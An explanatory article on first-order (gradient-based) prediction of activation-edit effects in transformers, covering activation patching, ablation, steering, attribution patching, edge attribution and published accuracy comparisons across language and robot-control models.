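# Predicting the Effect of Activation Edits in Neural Networks: First-Order Sensitivities, Linear Regimes and Green's Functions

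## What is an activation edit, and why predict its effect instead of measuring it?

An activation edit is a change to one of a neural network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. A researcher can overwrite an activation or add something to it, let the rest of the computation run, and see how the output changes. People in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how trained networks produce their behaviour, rely heavily on such experiments.

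Measuring the effect of one edit is simple, but every edit needs its own run of the network, and there are many edits to test. First-order methods avoid these runs by estimating each edit's effect from derivatives taken on an unedited run. They assume that the network's response to a small enough change is roughly proportional to the change's size. Physicists treat complicated systems in the same way, and some of their tools carry over, such as the Green's function, which describes how a small disturbance at one place spreads to other places.

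### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "The capital of Spain is" is five tokens in GPT-2, a family of models from 2019 that is still often studied because it is small and public. For each token position, the model keeps a vector (768 numbers long in GPT-2 small), and each layer adds to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, credits the idea in its course notes to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

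Each layer makes two additions. Write h(ℓ, i) for the residual stream entering layer ℓ at position i. Then, following the layer equations in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026),

h(ℓ+1, i) = h(ℓ, i) + a(ℓ, i) + m(ℓ, i)

where a is the output of the attention heads and m is the output of the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the current position and earlier ones, so it is the part that moves information between tokens. An MLP works on one position at a time, and takes h + a as its input. It passes the vector through a wide row of units, the neurons, each of which applies a curved function to its input, and then projects the result back to the original width.

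Normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size before each attention or MLP step and before the final readout, so the effect of adding a given vector depends on how large the stream already is. At the last layer, a matrix converts the final position's vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of these exponentials.

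### Patching Paris into Spain

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, experiment on GPT-2 with pairs of prompts such as "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of France is". Take the Spanish prompt as the base run, which is the one to edit, and the French prompt as the source run, which supplies the replacement. The output measure M is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Madrid". Activation patching then goes like this:

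1. Run the model on the French prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Spanish prompt and record M.
3. Run it on the Spanish prompt again, but at one chosen site (say, the output of a particular attention head at the final token) put in the value saved from the French run. Recompute everything after that site and record M again.

The effect of the patch is M in the patched run minus M in the base run. Suppose M is −4 on the Spanish prompt, +4 on the French prompt, and +1 in the patched run. The patch has then raised M by 5, which is 5/8 of the difference between the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, report effects as this kind of fraction, where 0 means the patch didn't change M and 1 means it produced the whole difference.

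Patching reveals little about what the two prompts have in common. Both are English sentences asking for a capital city, so a component that only represents "the next word should be a city" has nearly the same activation in both runs, and swapping it changes little. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the same sentence in Italian finds the ones that store the language. A patching result therefore depends on how the two prompts differ, and a component with no effect on one pair may well matter on another.

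An edit's effect also depends on its position and depth. When Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez added the full France-minus-Spain difference to the residual stream at the final token, it had little effect in early layers and a large effect near the end of the network. Presumably, in the early layers, attention has not yet moved information about the country to the final word, "is", so there is little difference to add there.

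Exchanging the base and source runs can change the size of the measured effect as well as its sign. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy case in which components A and B feed a third component, and the behaviour appears only if both are active. In a run without the behaviour, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still missing. In a run with the behaviour, knocking out either component removes it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one produces the behaviour, but knocking one out has no effect. Backup heads in real models are somewhat like this second case, since they take over when an earlier head fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, this compensation replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so the measured effect of patching such a head can be much smaller than its usual contribution.

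Papers use conflicting names for the two runs. Zhang and Nanda copy from a "clean" run into a "corrupted" one. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) call the run they edit "clean" and copy from a "noise" prompt. In their prompt-pair experiments, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez use "source prompt" for the prompt whose run they edit. Using "base" and "source" in the sense above avoids most of the confusion.

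### Ablation, steering and the displacement δ

Patching is one of several ways to edit an activation. In ablation, which is cruder, the researcher replaces the activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset and sees what stops working. Steering adds a vector to the existing activation, often the difference between activations on two contrasting prompts, to change the model's behaviour in a chosen way.

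All of these amount to adding a displacement δ to the activation that was already there. Call that activation a.

| Edit | New value | Displacement δ |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | a′, the value in the source run | a′ − a |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −a |
| Mean ablation | ā, the dataset average | ā − a |
| Steering with vector v at strength α | a + αv | αv |

One can also patch only part of an activation, such as a single direction in the residual stream, by adding to a only the projection of a′ − a onto that part.

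Writing every edit as a + δ is mostly a change of notation, but it makes some properties of edits easier to see. Swapping the base and source runs in a patch reverses the sign of δ and keeps its size, but the two effects need not be equal and opposite, because the network starts from a different state each time. A steering vector is the same on every prompt, and the researcher chooses its strength. In a patch, the two prompts determine δ, so it may not be small, which matters a lot for methods that use derivatives.

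(The equivalence between replacing and adding is exact only for one edit at a time. If someone edits two sites in the same run and the earlier one feeds the later one, then the value at the later site has already shifted when the second edit arrives. Overwriting it still gives the source value; adding the precomputed δ gives something else. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, write edits as additive shifts and measure each component's effect in isolation, so the problem does not come up there.)

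Some edits leave the network in a less natural state than others. A component may never output a vector of zeros in normal use, for example. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching from a second prompt partly because it tends to keep activations closer to values that the model normally produces. Zhang and Nanda found some evidence that this matters when they compared two ways of spoiling a prompt before restoring individual activations. One swaps a key word for a similar one, and the other adds random noise to the word's vector. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect across MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise. In another task, the heads that copy the correct name into the answer kept their usual attention pattern under word swapping, with the names exchanged, but split their attention between both names under noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words where possible,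 though they call their evidence tentative.

### Choosing the output measure

A model outputs tens of thousands of logits, so to compare edits we need to reduce each edit's effect to one number. Most work on first-order prediction uses a logit difference like the one above. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. The average logit difference in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) was about 3.5 in favour of the correct name. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 33 times as probable as the alternative (e^3.5 ≈ 33).

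One reason to use the logit difference rather than the probability of the right answer is that, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, the residual stream is a sum of contributions and the logit difference is a linear function of that sum, up to the final normalisation. A component that writes a fixed amount towards "Paris" therefore changes the logit difference by about the same amount whatever the other components do. Its effect on the probability can vary much more, because adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

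Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda show this in GPT-2 small, on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Mary". One head is known to work against the correct name. In the base run the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The head scored −0.022, which did not stand out from the spread across all heads, but it was detectable using the logit difference.

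Logit differences also have a flaw. In the Paris example, a patch that only disrupts the computation, so that the model gives both cities equal probability, moves M from −4 to 0. That is half of a full transfer by the fraction-of-the-gap score, even though the patch carried no information about France. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the individual logits as well.

Measures such as accuracy, or the rank of the right answer, are worse for exploratory work because they don't register contributions that fail to push the answer over a threshold. They are also useless for first-order prediction because they stay flat and then jump, so their derivative is zero almost everywhere.

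### Counting the runs

Exhaustive patching needs one forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) for each component, at each position, for each prompt pair. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, so one prompt pair with five token positions takes 720 patched runs. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez used 20 country pairs. Patching every head on 20 five-token pairs would take 14,400 runs, or less than two and a half minutes at a hundred runs a second.

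(There is a saving available here. The words "The capital of" come before the country, and attention only draws on current and earlier positions, so the activations at those three tokens are identical in both runs and δ is zero. Only two positions need patching. The saving disappears when the prompts differ from the first word.)

GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, or 36,864 in total. Doing the same for every neuron would take 184,320 runs for one prompt pair and about 3.7 million for twenty. At the same speed, this would take a little over ten hours for one behaviour in one of the smallest language models still studied. Nanda (2023) similarly says in *Attribution Patching* that patching everything is fine for small models or coarse components, but becomes impractical for individual neurons, pairs of heads or large models.

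The count grows with both the model and the prompt. For Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron-and-position combinations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Even at a hundred runs a second, a very optimistic rate for a model of that size, running the model once for each combination would take more than ten months. That covers only one prompt pair, and they define a component's effect as an average over many pairs.

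Steering, by contrast, has no finite list of edits to test, because v can be any direction in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, at any strength.

### The prediction problem

So the problem is this. Someone has run the model on the base prompt and has all its activations. They have a proposed displacement δ at some site where the activation is a. They want

ΔM(δ) = M(a + δ) − M(a)

without running the model with a + δ in it. In patching they also need the source run, since that is where δ comes from, but a single source run supplies the displacements for every component at once. Attribution patching, the best-known method, gets its estimates from the gradient of M.

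The estimates have several uses, which need different levels of accuracy. Screening needs the least. Kramár and colleagues rank components by estimated effect, then patch them in that order to measure the actual effects. An overestimate wastes one run. An underestimate is more serious, because a component near the bottom of the list is never patched and its importance goes unnoticed, so they focus on false negatives.

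Another use is finding circuits, the subnetworks responsible for a particular behaviour. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the importance of each connection between components and prune the least important ones. This use relies more heavily on the estimates, since they decide what stays in the circuit. Zhang and colleagues warn that getting individual effects right does not imply that the resulting circuit is faithful when someone intervenes on all its parts together.

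With steering, the estimate can help researchers choose which direction to use. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez note that one gradient at a site is enough to predict the effect of every direction there, whereas testing them directly would take a separate run for each.

In each case the measured effect is the standard, but estimates can be scored against it in different ways. Zhang and colleagues take the average absolute difference between estimated and measured effects. Kramár and colleagues patch components in the order the estimates rank them and count how many patches it takes to find the most important ones. A method that doubled every effect would score poorly on the average difference even though it ranked the components perfectly, so a claim that first-order predictions are accurate means little unless the reader knows which score was used.

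## How does one gradient predict the effect of many edits?

The predicted effect of an edit is the slope of M at the unedited activation, multiplied by the edit. This is the ordinary linear approximation from calculus. A single backward pass through the network gives the slopes for every activation, so the method takes little compute.

### From the Taylor expansion to a dot product

Keep the prompt and the weights fixed, and treat M as a function of the one activation we want to edit. A change to that activation passes through the rest of the network as usual, so the function includes everything downstream. The Taylor expansion of M around the unedited value a is

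M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

The gradient ∇M(a) is a vector of the same length as a. Each entry is the rate at which M changes when that one number changes and the others stay put. H is the matrix of second derivatives, and the dots stand for terms of third order and above. Subtracting M(a) from both sides and dropping everything after the gradient term leaves

ΔM(δ) ≈ ∇M(a)·δ

This is the first-order prediction, and the gradient in it is the sensitivity of M to the activation. If an activation consists of two numbers and the sensitivity is (2, −1), an edit of (0.1, 0.3) has a predicted effect of 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.3 = −0.1.

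As an edit gets smaller, the dropped terms shrink faster than the first-order term we keep. Halving the edit halves the first-order term but quarters the curvature term, ½ δᵀHδ, so the first-order term dominates for a small enough edit unless it is zero. This argument assumes that M is smooth. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) states that the standard parts of a transformer are smooth, except for normalisation when its input has zero variance. The argument does not establish how small the edit must be.

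Take an attention head that chooses between two tokens. Let a be the score of the first token minus the score of the second. With only two tokens, the softmax reduces to the logistic function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which gives the share of attention on the first token. Suppose that full attention to the first token contributes 4 to M, that full attention to the second contributes nothing, and that everything after the head is linear. Then

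M(a) = 4σ(a)

At a = 0, the head splits its attention equally and M is 2. The slope is 4σ(0)(1 − σ(0)) = 1, so the predicted effect equals the size of the edit.

| Edit to a | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.81 |

The prediction for the larger edit is impossible, because M can't exceed 4 and therefore can't rise by more than 2 from its value at a = 0. The slope at that point contains no information about this limit.

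The prediction's accuracy also depends on which quantity we treat as the activation. If we use the attention weight w = σ(a) instead of the score difference a, then M = 4w is linear and both predictions are exact. Kramár and colleagues make a similar choice for MLP neurons, using the neuron's value after the nonlinearity rather than before it. Patching either value gives the same result, but M is closer to linear in the value after the nonlinearity.

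### Sensitivities at every site from one backward pass

To see how one pass can cover the whole network, write g(ℓ, i) for the gradient of M with respect to h(ℓ, i), the residual stream entering layer ℓ at position i. Suppose we already know these gradients for layer ℓ+1. A small change to h(ℓ, i) alters the next layer's stream at position i and, through attention, at later positions. The chain rule adds up what each of these changes does to M:

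g(ℓ, i) = Σⱼ J(ℓ; j, i)ᵀ g(ℓ+1, j), summing over positions j ≥ i

Here J(ℓ; j, i) is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of h(ℓ+1, j) with respect to h(ℓ, i). The calculation starts at the output, where the gradient of a logit difference is easy to write down, and works back one layer at a time. In practice the software computes the products without building the matrices.

This is backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks. To get the weight gradients that training needs, backpropagation also computes gradients with respect to the activations, and here we keep those instead. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes.

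It matters that M is a single number. A forward run with one edit gives the effect of that edit on every output, while a backward pass gives the first-order effect of every edit on one output. Someone who wants to follow the "Paris" and "Madrid" logits separately needs a backward pass for each, although the forward runs can stay as they are. (Subtracting one gradient from the other then gives the gradient of the logit difference for free.)

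All the attention heads in a layer also share a sensitivity. They add their outputs to the same residual stream, so a given vector has the same effect on M whichever head it comes from. The heads' scores differ only because their displacements differ. In GPT-2 small, 12 gradient vectors at each position, one per layer, are enough to score the outputs of all 144 heads.

### The attribution patching algorithm

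Attribution patching applies the first-order prediction to every component at once. Nanda introduced it under that name in 2023, in a write-up of an unfinished project from his time at the AI company Anthropic. For one prompt pair:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the base prompt, save its activations and compute M.
3. Run a backward pass from M through the base run, and save the gradient at every activation.
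4. At each site, subtract the base activation from the source activation, multiply the result by the gradient entry by entry, and add up the products.

The fourth step uses only subtraction, multiplication and addition, so it takes very little compute, and researchers can repeat it for heads, neurons or whole layers without running the model again. In Nanda's example, GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, which is roughly 30,000 times less compute.

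For the 20 country pairs, attribution patching needs 40 forward passes and 20 backward passes. Together they take about as much computation as 80 forward passes, so they would take less than a second at a hundred forward passes per second. The same passes score every neuron. Doing that with activation patching would take about 3.7 million patched runs. The number of passes doesn't grow with the number of components, so even Chinchilla needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair.

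To average estimates over many prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues first take the absolute value of each one. This prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling, which they found happens frequently. For example, a component that raises M by 1 on half the pairs and lowers it by 1 on the other half scores 1 instead of 0. However, the average no longer shows whether a component raises or lowers M.

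Predicting the effect of zero ablation takes even less compute, because δ is −a and no source run is needed. Nanda's attention attribution uses this by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient on an ordinary piece of text. The product is the predicted effect of setting that weight to zero, with the sign reversed. The method works on any text where a head does something interesting, but it has no second prompt to control for shared behaviour. On a sentence that ends with one of two names, for example, it can pick out both the connections that choose between the names and those that detect that a name should come next.

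The approximation is older than its use on language models. Kramár and colleagues trace it to Figurnov and colleagues (2016) and Molchanov and colleagues (2017), who wanted to reduce the computation convolutional networks need by removing the parts that mattered least. Removing a part is zero ablation, so its estimated effect is −∇M·a, where M is the training loss. Michel and colleagues (2019) used a similar formula to prune attention heads. Interpretability researchers mostly look at the parts with high scores, which pruning keeps.

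Attribution patching is still the usual baseline in 2026. Zhang and Wang call it a "standard localization primitive", and Zhang and colleagues' method starts with its estimate and corrects it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies attribution patching to models that control robots from images and written instructions, but how closely it agreed with activation patching varied by model.

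The same reasoning works for weights. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare a pretrained model with a version of it trained to follow instructions. They copy one component's weights from the trained version into the original and measure whether an internal direction associated with following the instruction reappears. Doing this for every neuron would take too much computation, so they multiply the difference in weights by the gradient with respect to the weights and use the result to choose which components to test by copying.

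### Scoring connections between components

A component's score includes its effect along every path to the output, so it doesn't show which later components use what it wrote. To find out, researchers patch the edges between components. The input to each head or MLP is the sum of everything earlier components have written to the residual stream. An edge patch changes one term of that sum by replacing the sender's base output with its source output, only in the receiver's input.

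A model has far more edges than components. An attention head reads the stream through its queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and its values, which determine what it copies, so each pair of heads in different layers has three edges. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers, with 144 pairs of heads in each, which gives 66 × 144 × 3 = 28,512 edges between heads alone. Patching them one at a time would take 28,512 runs for each prompt pair, even if each patch covered all positions at once.

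The first-order version takes the displacement from one end of the edge and the gradient from the other:

edge score = (sender's source output − sender's base output) · (gradient of M at the receiver's input)

The gradient must measure only the effect that passes through the receiver. Nanda suggests imagining that the receiver has its own copy of the residual stream, which no other component reads, and differentiating with respect to that copy. Syed and colleagues show why one backward pass is enough. The receiver's input is a sum, so adding a vector to one incoming edge has the same effect as adding it to the whole input, and all the edges into a receiver therefore share one gradient. At each position, 144 displacements and 432 gradients (three per head) are enough to score the 28,512 edges.

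Syed and colleagues' method, edge attribution patching, averages these scores over prompt pairs, ranks the edges by absolute value and keeps the top k as the circuit. Nanda points out that the scores of all the edges into a receiver, including the edge from the token embeddings, add up to the score of the receiver's whole input.

For edges, the number of dot products grows with the square of the number of components, which brings back some of the computation that the gradient saved. Kramár and colleagues calculate that, for a model with 2.8 billion parameters, these dot products take more computation than obtaining the displacements and gradients, even if each MLP layer counts as one component. The gap is much wider if each neuron counts as a component.

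Some choices of M also make the method fail completely. Earlier work on circuit discovery recommended the KL divergence, which measures how far the edited model's output distribution is from the unedited one. This divergence is never negative and is zero before any edit, so it is at its minimum in the unedited run. Its gradient there is zero, so every edge gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues avoid this by using task-specific measures such as the logit difference.

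### Effects should scale and add

The first-order prediction is linear in δ, which researchers can test by running the edits. The measured effect should be proportional to the size of the edit, so doubling δ should double the effect and reversing δ should change only its sign. The effect of two small edits made together should equal the sum of their separate effects.

In the example with M(a) = 4σ(a), the effect is roughly proportional to the edit only when the edit is small. An edit of 0.5 has an effect of 0.49, so an edit of 3 should have an effect of 2.94, but the actual effect is 1.81. Reversing the edit doesn't reveal this failure, because the curve is symmetric around a = 0 and an edit of −3 has exactly the opposite effect, −1.81. It's therefore worth trying several sizes as well as both signs. Additivity also fails, since two edits of 1.5 each have an effect of 1.27 alone, but together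 their effect is 1.81 rather than 2.54.

Additivity can also fail when each edit, made alone, has exactly the effect the gradient predicts. In the earlier toy case, a behaviour appears only if components A and B are both active, which can be written as M = AB. The sensitivity of M to A is the value of B, and its sensitivity to B is the value of A, so both sensitivities are 0 in a run where A and B are 0. The method therefore predicts no effect from switching on either component or both. This is correct for either one alone but wrong for both, because M goes from 0 to 1. The missing 1 comes from the curvature term, which multiplies the two edits by the mixed second derivative of M.

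Zhang and Wang note that joint patches add a mixed term like this for each pair of components, and that the number of second-derivative calculations needed to measure all these terms grows with the square of the number of components. The terms matter when adding up scores to estimate a whole circuit's effect, but they don't change a ranking of components by their individual effects.

Patching A and B one at a time would also miss their joint effect. Nanda suggests patching in the components already known to matter and computing a new gradient from that run. With B set to 1, the sensitivity to A becomes 1, so attribution patching detects A's effect. Each new starting run requires new forward and backward passes.

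Adding scores across layers can also count part of an effect twice, even if the network is perfectly linear. Nanda says that an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, but that one can't add the scores of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8. Part of the later head's displacement may exist only because the earlier head's output differs between the two prompts. If so, both scores include the effect that travels from the earlier head through the later one. Overwriting both heads produces that effect only once, so the sum of the scores is off by that amount. For edits that add fixed vectors, the first-order effects do add across layers.

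### Which run supplies the gradient

The gradient should come from the base run, because that is where the edit starts. Exchanging the two prompts reverses the displacement, but it also changes the gradient. In the M = AB example, both sensitivities are 0 in the run where the components are off and 1 in the run where they are on. Starting from the run where they are on, the method correctly predicts that switching off either component alone lowers M by 1. But it predicts that switching off both lowers M by 2, when the real fall is 1.

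Published methods differ in which run they edit. Nanda mainly edits the run with the wrong answer and takes the gradient there, but notes that the method works in either direction. Syed and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues edit the run that shows the behaviour. When Kramár and colleagues tried the opposite direction on a task that involves completing a sentence with the right name, their refined version of the method did notably worse, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

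One can also take the gradient at a point between the two activations. For the edit from a = 0 to a = 3, the slope at the start predicts 3, and the slope at the end, where the curve is nearly flat, predicts far too little. The slope halfway, at a = 1.5, is about 0.60 and predicts 1.79, very close to the actual 1.81. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares predictions from base and midpoint gradients. On mirrored sets, to leading order, base gradients give twice the error of midpoint gradients, with the opposite sign. However, a single backward pass can't give all the midpoint gradients, because moving one component halfway while the others start from the base run puts the network in a different state for each component.

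## How close are first-order predictions to measured effects?

In published tests, first-order predictions range from almost perfect agreement with activation patching to no agreement. The results vary partly because the tests involve different edits and models, and partly because they use different measures of accuracy.

### Effect sizes, rankings and circuits

Suppose three components have measured effects of 2, 1 and 0.01 on M, and predicted effects of 1, 0.5 and 0.03. The predicted sizes are poor, since the two large effects are predicted at half their measured values, but the ranking is correct. If the circuit for this behaviour consists of the first two components, keeping the two components with the highest predictions recovers it exactly.

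Recovering a circuit doesn't require putting its components in the right order. The result is usually compared with a circuit that earlier researchers pieced together rather than with measured effects, and Syed and colleagues warn that these earlier circuits are imperfect.

Relative error, the obvious score for sizes, divides the error by the measured effect, so it can grow without limit as that effect approaches zero. In the example, the relative errors are 50%, 50% and 200%. The component with the smallest effect gets the worst score, although its prediction is off by only 0.02. Many components in a network have almost no effect on a given task, so an average over all components could mostly reflect these unimportant ones.

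Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez soften this problem by adding a small constant ε₀ to the denominator:

relative error = |measured − predicted| / (|measured| + ε₀)

They also report the absolute error, which stays meaningful when the effect is tiny. Zhang and Wang instead pick the five components with the largest measured effects, average the absolute errors of the predictions for those components, and divide by the range of the measured effects. If we use only the top two components of the example, the average error is 0.75 and the range is 1.99, which gives 38%.

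A useless method that predicts zero for every component would have an error of 75% in the example, and it can't have an error above 100% as long as some component has no effect. So an error of 60% or 70% is very bad, even though it may sound like partial success.

### Early tests on small models

Nanda compared predicted and measured effects in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. The predictions were good for the outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns of attention heads, and for the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers, except the first MLP. They were bad for the residual stream, though they still showed roughly where the important information was.

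Nanda's rule of thumb is that the approximation is decent for small activations, such as head outputs, and bad for big ones, such as a residual stream. Size is relative to the rest of the stream because of normalisation. The first MLP is a special case because, in GPT-2 small, it seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings. There are only about 50,000 tokens, so Nanda doubts that values partway between those for two tokens behave smoothly. His evidence is a set of scatter plots for one task in one small model, so it supports little more than a rule of thumb.

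Nanda also noticed an odd result with backup heads, which take over when an earlier head fails. The changes in a backup head can cancel out over a full patch, so the measured effect is small even though the initial slope is steep. The prediction is then wrong, possibly even in sign, but it does show that the head is worth examining. Nanda thinks this may be an advantage, since activation patching alone would miss the head.

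Syed and colleagues compared the predicted and measured effects of patching each edge in a small model that completes Python docstrings, which describe what a function does. A straight-line fit accounted for only 27% of the variation (R² = 0.27). The correlation, which is the square root of R², is about 0.52.

The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, and Syed and colleagues infer that the predictions make edges look about twice as important as they are. But in an ordinary regression, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. Here 0.531 is about 0.52 × 1.02, so the predicted and measured effects had nearly the same spread, and the slope is low mainly because the correlation is weak. If the predictions had uniformly overestimated the effects by a factor of two, their spread would have been twice as large as that of the measured effects. The predictions did overestimate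 the effects for the outliers. When Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its base value to its source value, the curve of M flattened, so the initial slope gave a prediction that was too high.

Despite these errors, the predictions recovered known circuits well. Syed and colleagues varied how many edges they kept, and each time compared the share of the known circuit they had found with the share of other edges they had included. Their method gave the best overall trade-off on two of three tasks, while ACDC, an earlier algorithm that prunes edges by actually patching them, did best on the third. On IOI, only six edges with a predicted effect beyond ±0.25 lay outside the known circuit. Rough estimates can be enough to recover a circuit, because they only have to separate edges with substantial effects from the many edges with hardly any.

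### Errors in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters

Zhang and Wang provide the broadest set of measurements, covering 14 model-task combinations with 35 to 280 prompts each. The models range from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-9B. They define M as the log-probability of the correct next token rather than a logit difference.

They use three tasks, which are IOI, Greater-Than and completing factual statements. In Greater-Than, the model reads something like "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 42. For IOI, they swap the names in the prompt to get a contrasting prompt. For the other two tasks, they replace the token at position 3 with a random token from the vocabulary. The errors below are for uncorrected attribution patching, on the scale that uses the five largest measured effects.

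| Model | IOI | Greater-Than | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 44.1% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | – | 41.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 7.4% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8% |

The lowest figure, 7.4% for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, is doubtful. Zhang and Wang note that the task requires patching a single token for a two-digit number, and that Gemma's tokenizer splits such numbers in two. They give this as the reason for leaving most other methods out of that row, but still report an error for attribution patching. Without the 7.4% figure, the errors range from 14.8% to 68.7%.

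On IOI, the errors are similar in all five models, between about 15% and 22%. Llama-3.1-8B has roughly 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, yet its error is less than two percentage points higher. Error doesn't vary consistently with model size elsewhere in the table either. Factual completion has the largest errors for every model with a result for it, and they are so large that the predicted effect sizes are of little use.

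### Good rankings with missing heads

The rankings in the same experiments were more accurate. Zhang and Wang average the absolute score of each head over the prompts, rank the heads, and use Kendall's τ to compare this ranking with the one from activation patching. Kendall's τ is the share of head pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A random ranking gives a τ of about 0, and a perfect one gives 1.

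Kendall's τ ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on IOI, where the two rankings agreed on about 68% of pairs, to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on the factual task, where they agreed on about 86%. Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model with a reported ranking, had a τ of 0.41 on IOI.

The predicted sizes were off by 52% in the case with the best ranking, but by only 22% in the case with the worst. A low τ can be fairly harmless, because τ also counts pairs of heads that both have almost no effect, and their order is unimportant. For Pythia-410M on IOI, the five heads with the highest predicted effects included, on average, about 82% of the five with the largest measured effects.

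A high τ can also be misleading. On the factual task, the same comparison of the top five gives 47% for Gemma-2-2B, 46% for Llama-3.1-8B and 31% for Pythia-410M. Zhang and Wang make this comparison on each prompt and then average the results, whereas they calculate τ from rankings already averaged over prompts. Averaging the rankings first probably removes much of the disagreement, so a ranking that looks fine for a whole dataset may be unreliable for a single prompt.

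On IOI in GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) has a measured effect of 0.765 and a predicted effect of 0.174, which is too low by a factor of 4.4. The head ranks seventh by activation patching but only 27th by predicted effect. The other 19 heads in the measured top 20 are all in the predicted top 20. A researcher who patched only the 20 heads with the highest predictions would never test L4H11 and would leave it out of the circuit. Kramár and colleagues try to prevent this kind of false negative.

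### Two robot controllers with opposite results

Most tests use language models and short sentences. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* compares predicted and measured effects in the robot-control models GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. The base run uses an altered instruction, and the source run uses the original. Some alterations are slight, such as replacing a word with a synonym. Others reverse a direction ("left" becomes "right"), name an object that isn't there, or delete the instruction.

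The edits replace activations just after the attention step in a layer of the module that generates the movements. M is the squared difference between the model's output and a target from a recorded demonstration, so helpful edits lower M.

In GR00T N1.7, predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.946 and a rank correlation of 0.972. In π0.5, the corresponding figures were 0.089 and 0.097, neither distinguishable from zero. Both models were tested with the same method, tasks and kind of edit.

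(A correlation of 0.946 doesn't mean that the sizes are right. It would stay the same if every prediction were ten times too small.)

The worst errors in π0.5 were predictions with the wrong sign. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, restoring the activations from the original instruction lowered M by about 0.05 to 0.35, whereas the gradient predicted an increase of 0.0002 to 0.0013. These predictions were also far too small in magnitude. For the other edits, the signs were mostly right, but the predictions tended to be too small.

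Reversed directions don't account for the whole failure. Without them, the rank correlation in π0.5 rises to 0.251, which still isn't significant at the usual 5% level, and the ordinary correlation barely changes. The cause is unclear. The two models bring the instruction into the movement module differently, but they also differ in other ways. The paper is also inconsistent about where in π0.5 the errors occur. It reports the largest errors in the early layers in one passage, but in another, which sets aside the reversed directions, it reports growing underestimates in the later layers.

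### Amplitude sweeps in GPT-2

The comparisons so far use edits of a fixed size. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez vary the size. They choose a direction u in the residual stream, add αu for a range of strengths α, and look at how the change in M departs from a straight line. If s is the slope of M near α = 0, the nonlinearity is

η_nl(α) = |ΔM(αu) − αs| / |αs|

A second measure tests whether effects add. For two directions u₁ and u₂, the superposition error is

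η_sup(α) = |ΔM(αu₁ + αu₂) − ΔM(αu₁) − ΔM(αu₂)| / (|ΔM(αu₁)| + |ΔM(αu₂)|)

with a small lower limit on the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

The attention example from the previous section, M(a) = 4σ(a), gives a sense of scale. Starting from a = 0, the nonlinearity is 0.02 for an edit of 0.5, 0.20 for an edit of about 1.8, and 0.40 for an edit of 3. The superposition error for two edits of 1.5 each is 0.29.

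In the GPT-2 experiment, the prompt is a list of capitals that ends with "The capital of Spain is". M is usually the logit of "Madrid" minus the logit of "London". For edits to the final token at layer 7, both errors stayed mostly below 0.20 over the plotted range. The exceptions include very small edit strengths, where the ratio is unstable because its denominator is close to zero.

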